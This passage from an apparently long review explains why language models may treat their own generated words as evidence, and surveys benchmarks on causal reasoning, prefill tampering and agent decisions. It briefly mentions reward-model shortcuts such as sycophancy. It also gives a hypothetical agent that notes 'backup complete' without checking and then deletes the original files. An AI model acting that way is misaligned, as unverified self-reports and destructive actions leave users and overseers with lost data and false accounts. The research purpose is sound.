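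Correcting one shortcut at a time may not work, because shortcuts can be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that a model trained to exploit only length also becomes more sycophantic, and vice versa. Length is also not purely a shortcut, since a longer answer sometimes earns a higher reward because it contains more useful information. A reward model that ignored length completely could be as wrong about some answers as one that relied on it.

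## Do language models treat their own words as actions or as evidence?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the first stage of training, nearly all the text it reads comes from other writers, who often knew things that the text doesn't record. Someone who writes that a museum opens at ten has probably checked. If the model writes the same sentence because it happened to sample "ten", the sentence is no evidence of when the museum opens. A model that treats both sentences as equally strong evidence makes the error of self-delusion.

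### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simple example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

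Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

This is correct as long as the expert chooses. Now let the model choose. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. It then reads its choice back and predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. But the prize's location had no influence on this choice, so the choice can't reveal the location:

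P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The prize's location is a confounder, like severity in the hospital example. The hospital's model does harm only if someone uses it to choose a treatment, but in a model that generates sequences, the same problem can arise at every step because each output becomes part of the next input.

The right answer depends on what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player opened, opening box 1 would put the prize there, and certainty would be justified. Language models face both situations, since writing that a door was locked makes it locked in a story but not in an answer about a real building. So a model can't avoid self-delusion by ignoring everything it has written.

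### Why a loss can raise confidence

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has to imitate the expert for twenty rounds without being told which arm is best.

These probabilities determine how much one pull should change the odds that the chosen arm, rather than any other particular arm, is the best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so a model that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies these odds by 6. A payout multiplies them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and a loss by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.

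| Result of the pull | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| The arm doesn't pay | odds × 2 | odds × 1/3 |

A deluded model therefore becomes more confident that an arm is the best when that arm loses. If the first pull loses, the probability it assigns to that arm being the best rises from 20% to 33%, although it should fall to about 8%.

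The simulated runs followed this pattern. The model treated its pulls as evidence in three runs, and two of them settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In the three runs that treated pulls as interventions, the model tried several arms and came to favour the best one. At each step, it drew a guess about the best arm from its current probabilities and did what the expert would do if the guess were true, a method known as Thompson sampling.

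Language models behave similarly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested them on a ten-armed version of the game, with one action repeated up to 100 times in the history they read. The models tended to choose that action again even when another arm had given higher rewards. Reinforcement learning weakened this tendency but didn't eliminate it. Self-delusion would produce this behaviour, but so would a tendency to continue any repetitive pattern.

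### Learning from the expert's answers

To correct the error, Ortega and colleagues propose training with an expert who knows the hidden fact. Each step works like this:

- The model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take.
- It samples its own action from these probabilities, and that action goes into the history.
- The expert names the action they would have taken at this point.
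- Training raises the probability of the expert's action. It neither rewards nor penalises the action the model took.

They call this counterfactual teaching because the expert's answer may describe an action that nobody took. For observations, such as whether an arm paid, the model trains on what actually happened, and they call this factual teaching.

The method works because the history now contains pulls that the model made without knowing the best arm. Over many games, the model's choice of arm 3 carries no information about the best arm beyond what earlier payouts had revealed, so the network learns to rely on the payouts.

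DAgger also collects the expert's answers in states the imitator has reached, but it does so to prepare the imitator for unfamiliar situations. A network that already predicts the expert perfectly therefore gains little from DAgger, but self-delusion persists no matter how large the network and dataset are.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Suppose a recording comes from a machine whose best arm is 1, and the expert began by pulling arm 1. If the model pulls arm 3 instead while training on this recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 doesn't help, because 60% of those come from machines where arm 3 is the best. Training is supposed to remove this link between the pull and the best arm, and switching would restore it. The problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence.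 Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable, but leave open how to build those assumptions into training.

### The same problem in text

For a language model, the hidden variable θ is whatever the writer knew or intended. Suppose a person writes the words x₁ and x₃, and the model writes x₂ between them. The correct probabilities for θ are then

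P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is missing because the model generated x₂ without access to θ. A model that has only learned to predict text includes this factor. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the difference will be small if the rest of the conversation makes θ clear.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and, being unsure, guesses "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the model's input. People who state who wrote a paper usually know, so the model may go on to write as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

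They tested a similar case in a small transformer. A padlock opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The experts in the recordings know the whole code, so the lock opens as soon as they have flipped the right switches. A model trained on these recordings can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the last five. Since the experts never guessed wrong, the model tends to predict that its own guesses have opened the lock.

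Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The divergence between its predicted probabilities of success and the true ones fell from 1.39 to 0.18. How often it found the code barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because learning that its guesses might be wrong gave it no information about the code.

This remedy needs no expert, but it does need the labels. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own unchecked text will only confirm its delusions.

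### Misjudging one's own next moves

A related error, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the model's own later actions. Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. All other sequences lose.

A model trains on players who choose at random. After an opening diamond, these players complete the set only a quarter of the time. Among the games they won, the share that began with a diamond is

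P(diamond first | win) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

If the designers ask the model to play like a winner, it opens with a diamond in 1/3 of games and a heart in 2/3. After an opening diamond, it would always play two more, because every winner who opened with a diamond did. It would therefore win every game if it always opened with a diamond. Instead it wins only 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, because its choice of opening reflects how the random players would have continued.

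Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The new winning games that open with a diamond all complete the set, so the odds of opening with a diamond double with each retraining, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in games of this general kind, as long as the starting policy gives every action some chance.

Their test with noughts and crosses supports part of this. After two rounds of retraining, the average score of a model asked to win rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. But their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, and the theory predicts that incoherence will disappear only in the limit.

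Douglas and colleagues suggest that designers could leave such errors in place to limit what a powerful model can do. This would be hard to rely on, because they say the errors fade as a model trains on its own outputs, and developers now do a lot of that training. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

### Signs that models recognise their own text

If further training removes self-delusion, we might expect trained models to show some sign of distinguishing their own text from other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models have much lower entropy when reading their own text, which is such a sign. They had each of five models read all five models' answers to the same twenty questions. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers, so the effect isn't just due to one model writing unusually predictable prose.

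The effect grew with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no effect. At about 70 billion, a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own text than on other models' text (a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats).

They also compared successive versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model. Its developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to complete tasks with checkable results.

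| Stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | No clear difference from other models' text | No clear difference |
| After imitating examples | More certain | Less certain |
| After learning preferences | More certain | More certain |
| After reinforcement learning | Gap widens slightly | Gap widens most |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model acts and learns how its attempts turned out, so the effect is poor evidence that the remedy Douglas and colleagues describe has worked.

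Part of the effect comes from an internal record the models keep of how surprising the latest token was, given what they had just predicted. When Asvin G. and Lindsey altered the activations carrying this record, lower surprise made the next prediction more certain and higher surprise made it less certain. A model's own text rarely surprises it, so its certainty builds up. Even the original model, before further training, became more certain as it read predictable text. We might also expect this growing certainty from a model that treats its own words as evidence, although being certain of the next word is different from being certain of a fact.

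A different mechanism operates when someone asks a model directly whether its answer contains inserted text. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 to think of a food and describe it, and it correctly reported that nobody had written the opening of its answer for it. They then replaced its stored activations for the question with those for "Describe haggis". The same answer no longer matched the apparent intention, and the model reported that someone had inserted the opening. They induced such false reports for all eight topics they tried, from foods to philosophers. The replaced activations did not include those that track surprise and entropy.

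The experiment with the word "bread" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also suggests that models consult an earlier intention. Lindsey repeated it with 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words, and found that injecting the matching concept had an effect only when it came before the inserted word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

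### What models do when someone changes their words

Models seldom identify tampering with their output unless prompted to look for it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested 19 open-weight models on 100 factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model continued. In all 19 models, the replacement made the following words harder for the model to predict. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers included a remark about the odd word. Models wrote that a word had been switched in fewer than 0.1% of answers overall, and no single model did so in more than 1.3% of its answers.

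Models that commented on a swapped word usually invented an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the question. One apologised for the word and supplied what it had "meant to say". The rise in surprise is weak evidence of self-recognition, because an out-of-place word like "scarf" would make any writer's sentence harder to continue, and Cetoli did not make the same swaps in text by other writers. Cetoli also did not test the strongest models.

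In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models and measured detection separately from resistance. They used harmless questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and let the model continue. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

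Detection and resistance often came apart:

| Where the inserted text stood | Detected it but followed it | Returned to its usual answer without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model detected the tampering, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it stopped following the text. The question about tampering came after the model had continued writing, so some models that followed the text and later disowned it may have detected the tampering only when asked.

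### Recognising a guess without discounting it

In these experiments, someone else's words appear as the model's own. Self-delusion is the reverse problem, in which the model did write the words but may give them too much weight as evidence. For example, an agent might write "backup complete" in its notes without checking, read the note an hour later, correctly identify it as its own, and still delete the original files.

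A model that discounts its own words as evidence should still give them as much weight as the process that produced them deserves. If it works through a long calculation, the result is good evidence about the answer because the steps determined it, but its guess at a coin flip is no evidence of how the coin landed.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or replaced with "xx". When they hid its first answer and gave no new information, the model's confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been. When they showed its first answer, the model's confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer.

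When the visible answer was described as another model's, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The bias differs from the failure Ortega and colleagues predict. A model that couldn't tell its own words from other people's would give both the same weight, but Gemma gave an answer extra weight only when the answer appeared to be its own, so recognising authorship made the problem worse in this case.

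Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. They measure the model's confidence by the probability that it gives the same answer again, so a tendency to avoid contradicting itself would look like stronger belief. The model wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. On a question about which of two numbers was even, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced its own answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.

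*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar bias with errors. Tsui put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning corrected the mistake 64.5% less often when it was in their own turn. A model that corrected 80% of a user's mistakes, for example, would correct only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own turn. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap, so the models had the knowledge to correct it.

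Tsui attributes this to training data with few examples of writers correcting themselves. The two cases also differ in more than the apparent author, because the model starts a new reply in one and continues an old one in the other. The effect was smaller for mistakes the models had really made. They caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message, though the models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest.

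An unsupported assertion can also change which action a model chooses. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), experimenters added a sentence to a model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move in a grid task was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or above. The added sentence contained no new evidence about the grid, but the experiment didn't test the same sentence from another speaker, so we can't tell whether its apparent author mattered.

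### How to test for discounting

A direct test needs a fact that the model can't know. To put the two-box problem in words, suppose an envelope holds a red or a blue card, chosen by a coin flip. The prompt contains a log in which clerks look inside, write down the colour, always correctly, and then open the envelope in public. The model has to write the next entry without any information about the card, and then forecast what the public will see.

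Researchers would compare the model's forecast after its own entry with its forecasts after the same entry from other sources:

| Who names the colour | Correct probability that the card matches |
|---|---|
| The model, by guessing | 50% |
| A clerk who hasn't looked | 50% |
| A clerk who has looked | Close to 100% |

One could measure self-delusion by dividing the effect of the model's own guess on its forecast by the effect of an informed clerk's entry. If the forecast rises from 50% to 70% after the guess and from 50% to 95% after the clerk's entry, the score is 20/45, or 0.44. A score of 0 would mean that the model gives its own guess no weight as evidence, and 1 would mean that it treats the guess like the clerk's entry.

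The forecast should concern a consequence of the colour, such as which of two bells will ring, because a model that tends to be consistent would repeat the colour if asked for it. Researchers should also record the model's forecast before it guesses, in case it favours red from the start. They could use a separate set of arithmetic problems to check that the model still relies on its own words when they result from calculation. Asking the model whether a guess is evidence would not be enough, since it might explain the principle correctly but not apply it.

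There is no obvious reason why a network couldn't pass. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers trained on the behaviour of interacting agents kept separate internal estimates for each agent. This suggests that a network could also track its own part in a conversation separately.

Running the test on the successive versions of OLMo-3 would also show whether recognition and discounting develop together. Recognition appears once the model has learned to imitate examples. If Douglas and colleagues are right that models need to learn how their own attempts turn out, the self-delusion score should stay high at that stage and fall only after reinforcement learning.

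## Can language models reason about interventions and use the answer when they act?

Answering a causal question and acting on the answer can involve three separate abilities. A language model could recall from something it has read that the hospital's drug helps. It could compute the drug's effect from the hospital's table. And it could use that answer in a plan, so that when asked to cut spending, it keeps the drug even though the table's bottom row makes it look harmful. Most benchmarks measure recall or computation, but a system's actions depend on whether it uses the answer.

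### The "causal parrots" dispute

Observational data alone can't determine the effects of interventions. But Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that a model trained only to predict text can still answer some causal questions, because text already contains causal conclusions. For example, a model can learn from an encyclopedia that altitude lowers temperature, instead of working this out from measurements on mountains.

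One of their examples is that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, a country eats a lot of chocolate if a "wealth" coin and a second coin both land heads, and has many laureates if the wealth coin and a third coin both land heads. Then

P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

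If a model has read that wealth is the common cause, it can answer 1/4 without an experiment. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that all other correct causal answers from language models also repeat causal facts from the training data.

They acknowledge that most of this is very hard to check, and they tested only whether models answer correctly. Given statements such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", GPT-3 answered 45% of questions about the resulting chains correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. They suspect that GPT-4 was trained on an earlier version of their questions. But GPT-4 also answered correctly when the questions used made-up names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Unless those questions were also in its training data, GPT-4 can't have read about these causes before, so it must have applied a general rule about chains.

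### Tests that supply the facts

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes variables only by letters, to rule out recall. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then A and B must both cause C. If A and B are correlated, but independent once C is known, several causal graphs fit, so "A causes C" doesn't follow.

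GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conclusions and false ones. Random guessing scored 20.4. After training on the same kind of problem, the best model scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the conclusions and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that fine-tuning on examples or preferences, or putting examples in the prompt, leaves a model with limited ability to tell apart causal graphs that produce similar data. These methods don't include the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models, and *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do better than non-reasoning models at this task.

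CLadder, another 2023 benchmark by Jin and other colleagues, covers interventions directly. A program generates yes-or-no questions, each with a causal graph and usually some probabilities. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) generated 9,866 new questions. GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly, GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning 93.5%.

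These scores are hard to interpret because a simple classifier scored 86.8% using only features such as the question's length, its wording and a few of its numbers. A model can answer many questions about the effect of an action by comparing only the first two probabilities, though this shortcut gives the wrong answer on the bottom row of the hospital's table. When Clarke and colleagues removed the causal graph and background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

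Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned the generator's patterns from CLadder questions in their training data, but they can't confirm this without seeing that data. The removal test shows more about the benchmark than about the models, since a statistician forced to answer without the graph might guess correctly too. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 81.4% to 94.7%, which suggests that it computes at least some of the answers. But when asked for one-word answers, every GPT model they tested scored about 50%, no better than chance, on a similar benchmark called CounterBench, where the simple classifier scored 79.1%. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol are unlikely to have the same ability, so the prompt or the benchmark may partly explain their scores.

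A more realistic test gives an agent data and lets it write code. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates an artificial causal system, a story describing it and a table of noisy data. Some questions can't be answered from the data and story, and the agent must decline to answer them. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks scored as right or wrong, while the next ten models passed between 66.5% and 81.4%. There were only about 34 such tasks, each run three times, and they mix interventional questions with other kinds. Still, at least one current model can often compute a causal answer and recognise when the data and story don't support one.

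### Inferring a hidden value

Predicting what an action will do is easier than working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, separate the two using short computer programs. One program takes a known input x and a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose it returned −4 for x = 10. To find what it would have returned for x = 20, a model has to:

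- infer the hidden value: r − 10 = −4, so r = 6
- change x to 20 and keep r at 6
- compute the new result: 6 × 20 = 120

In the interventional version, the question states that r is 6, so there is nothing to infer. Reasoning models answered these questions almost perfectly.

Vashishtha and colleagues write that the same models answered fewer than half of the counterfactual questions correctly, but their detailed results show this only for programs with three hidden values. On those programs, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the exact answer 42.3% of the time. It scored 76.2% on short programs with one hidden value, 90.2% on longer ones and 74.4% on programs with "while" loops. When several hidden values fit the observation, a model had to list every possible result, so some errors may be incomplete answers.

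They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on short programs. Imitating a stronger model's solutions raised its score on these programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, but lowered its score on loops from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the scores to 67.8% on short programs and 8.1% on loops. It also helped with word problems, although training used only code. The models in this study are now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

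### Correct reasoning from wrong numbers

These tests mostly give the model the numbers or the data. A user who asks for advice often doesn't, so the model has to rely on what it knows about the population. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) argues from a theorem that if a model's observational probabilities are wrong, its answers about interventions aren't guaranteed to be correct, even if it has the right causal graph.

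The adjustment formula shows why. It weights each kind of patient by how common it is, P(u). If a model believes that 80% of the hospital's patients are severe cases, when the true share is 50%, it will forecast a recovery rate with the drug of

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

instead of 0.70. It would still be right that the drug adds 20 points, because the benefit is the same in both groups. But suppose another drug adds 20 points for severe cases and costs mild cases 10. With half the patients severe, giving it to everyone raises recovery by 5 points. A model that believes only 20% are severe would calculate 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 and advise against it.

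Plečko and colleagues tested models on US statistics about health, work, education and crime, such as how many people of a given age have used marijuana. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a crude baseline, and 100 meant matching the survey data. The best average scores were between 17 and 41, depending on the type of question and how the researchers asked it. On a subset of the harder tasks, giving the overall average for every group would have scored about 46, more than any model tested, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The study did not test answers about interventions, so the damage to those answers is inferred from the theorem. An agent that can analyse the relevant records itself also depends less on already knowing such statistics.

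### Caution that depends on the request

A model that can recognise weak causal evidence may not mention the weakness when someone asks for advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six scenarios in which companies' use of AI was correlated with some result, but there wasn't enough evidence that it was the cause. The models withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of replies when asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice about the same figures.

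Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the rate rose to between 71% and 100%. This request nearly tells a model what is wrong, so the higher rate shows that the models had the knowledge but not that they would have used it without the hint. Part of the drop may also be reasonable, since a manager sometimes has to decide on weak evidence, but a useful adviser would still say that the evidence is weak.

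### When looking changes what an agent can do

Unlike Okumura's test, which concerns what models write, *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests what agents do in a setting where an observation is itself an intervention. Normally, free information can't hurt someone deciding alone, because they can ignore it. In Zhang's 60 small story worlds, an agent may read records and then travel back in time once, usually to make a single change. The prompt contains one of two rules, which differ in a single paragraph. Under the harmless rule, reading only gives the agent information, but under the locking rule, whatever the agent has read stays true and any change that would contradict it fails.

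In one world, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head and must gather at the right parade gate. The head had only a 0.3 probability of getting onto the van, but the agent can go back and carry it there. A notice names the gate, which is equally likely to be east or west. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall.

Under the harmless rule, an agent that reads the notice can always succeed, whether or not it looks at the photo. Under the locking rule, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head on its stand, and the agent can then no longer load it. The chances of success are:

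| Records read | Chance of success under the locking rule |
|---|---|
| Notice only | 1 × 1 = 100% |
| Nothing | 1 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Notice and photo | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 30% |

Looking at the photo doesn't make it any less likely that the head was loaded. It removes the agent's ability to change the outcome.

Because the worlds are so small, a program can work through every possibility. For any set of records o that the agent has read, it calculates the best achievable chance of success, V*(o), and the best chance that remains after an action a, Q(o, a). The cost of an action is

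regret = V*(o) − Q(o, a)

For reading the photo first, this is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

In 30 of the worlds, the agent should leave such a trap record unread. In 15 others, it needs a record that locks nothing important. In the last 15, the most useful record locks a fact but is still worth reading. For example, a registration list fixes a lantern's category, but the agent only needs to know the category, not change it. An agent that reads everything or nothing can't do well on all 60.

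The table gives results for the 30 worlds with a trap, as percentages of 360 attempts per model and condition. The best possible policy succeeds in 91% of these attempts under the locking rule. The general reminder is that reading a record can make some changes impossible. Zhang placed it either once after the rule or under every record.

| Model | Trap read, harmless rule | Trap read, locking rule | Success, locking rule | Trap read, one reminder | Trap read, reminder at each record |
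|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 89 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 82 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 76 | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 67 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 45 | 71 | 70 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly under the harmless rule, so the locking rule caused their losses. They seem to have understood the locking rule. When a trap record had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried that change. Sonnet tried it in 39% of such cases, but only when no plan could succeed, and it nearly always wrote that the change would fail.

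The reminder under each record did not say which fact the record would lock. Notes that did worked no better, so the three models could evidently work this out themselves. With the reminder under each record, success rose to between 89% and 91%. The models also kept reading records they needed, which suggests they hadn't just become reluctant to read. The older GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either reminder.

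One of Haiku's replies shows where the knowledge went unused. In this world, a grandfather's scrolls had to be framed and a wall had to be booked, and the agent could fix only one of the two. The scrolls had been framed with probability 0.3 and the wall booked with probability 0.6. Haiku correctly noted that fixing the framing straight away gave a 0.6 chance of success. It also noted that if the framer's photo showed unframed scrolls, the task would fail whatever it did. It then read the photo, which cut the chance of success to 0.3. Under the harmless rule, reading it would have been right, because the agent could fix the wall if the scrolls were framed and the framing if they weren't:

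0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

Haiku had both numbers it needed under the locking rule but didn't compare them. Gathering information first is usually a good habit, and Lampinen and colleagues' agents did well by learning it. But here the models often kept to the habit after the prompt had given them a reason to stop.

### What a time-travel rule can't show

Zhang's results are good evidence that a model can know what an action will do and not use that knowledge unprompted, but poor evidence of how often this happens in real work. Observing can have effects in real work too, such as when a test uses up the only sample or opening a message sends a read receipt, but nobody states the rule in the prompt. Agents might do worse in these cases because they have to notice the effect themselves, or better because their training data include many similar ones. The experiment also can't show whether agents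 would take care when looking harms someone else, because only their own task is at stake.

The individual rates also depend on wording. Paraphrasing the locking rule raised Sonnet's trap reads from 56% to 77% and lowered Luna's from 39% to 25%, so the table doesn't reliably rank the models. Zhang did not control how long the models reasoned or test the strongest ones. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted and checked the worlds, and nobody independent has validated them yet.

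Zhang suggests that reminders may work better if they appear in each tool's description rather than once in the agent's general instructions. This is untested, and Zhang cites a study by Kovalenko and Redchych in which adding hints about effects to tool documentation made no measurable difference.

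## Does competent behaviour prove that an agent has a causal model?

An agent can know what an action will do and still choose badly, as Zhang's time travellers did. An overseer may also want to know whether an agent that reliably chooses well must know what causes what. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the 1970 theorem proves only that some best regulator acts as a fixed, possibly trivial, function of the system's state, and they prove a stronger result.

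### Agents that cope with interventions

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a score, or utility, U. Someone intervenes on the environment in a way σ, and the agent responds with a policy π_σ. Suppose its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average score, is at most δ after every intervention in a large set:

E_σ[U | π_σ] ≥ max_π E_σ[U | π] − δ

The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model P′ of its environment. For every variable v that influences the score,

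|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero when the regret δ is zero, and it grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The choices of an agent with zero regret therefore determine the causal graph and all its probabilities exactly. If the agent has some regret, the recovered graph may lack weak links, but it contains no false ones.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned, but it has other conditions:

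- The set must include interventions on every variable in the environment, even those the agent can't see. Each one changes a variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as setting it to a constant. The set also includes random mixtures of these changes.
- No single policy may be best in every version of the environment, since an agent could then do well without knowing anything about it.
- The agent's decision may affect its score, but not the environmental variables that the score depends on.
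- The environment must not be one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the score varies but never its average.

The agent may be told which intervention took place. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least the same knowledge.

### How a switch reveals a probability

Suppose each patient on a ward has either a bacterial or a viral infection, and the doctor can't tell which. An antibiotic cures every bacterial infection and no viral ones, and an antiviral does the reverse. The doctor scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. A researcher wants to know p, the share of infections that are bacterial when the ward's water filter is off, but sees only which drug the doctor chooses.

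The researcher tells the doctor that the next patient comes from this ward with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which every infection is viral. The chances of a cure are:

- antibiotic: qp
- antiviral: 1 − qp

The two are equal when qp = 1/2. If a perfect doctor switches from the antiviral to the antibiotic as q rises past 5/7, then p = 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

The researcher then turns the filter on. The doctor now prefers the antiviral for the ward's own patients, so the researcher mixes in purely bacterial cases instead. The doctor now switches drugs where q(1 − p) = 1/2. If this happens at q = 5/9, p is 0.1. Turning on the filter lowered p from 0.7 to 0.1, so the researcher has learned, without seeing a diagnosis or a cure, that the filter affects which infections people get.

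A doctor with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79 when the filter is off, and the researcher would infer p to be between 0.64 and 0.78. The full proof works backwards from the score in the same way. Once the researcher knows how the infection depends on its direct causes, they can use further switches to work out what those causes depend on.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when they allowed the agents a regret of 30% of the difference between the two decisions' average scores, the procedure found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the agents' choices instead of training a network, so the test shows how well the procedure tolerates errors, not whether trained agents meet its conditions.

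### When actions change the environment

The doctor's drug affects only the cure, as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore covers how the world responds to other people's interventions, but not the agent's own influence on it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings. Under certain conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

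Their workshop paper of the same year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives an algorithm and the worked example that the ward's probabilities come from. In one of its examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler. The month affects rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. The score rewards wet grass and penalises using the sprinkler.

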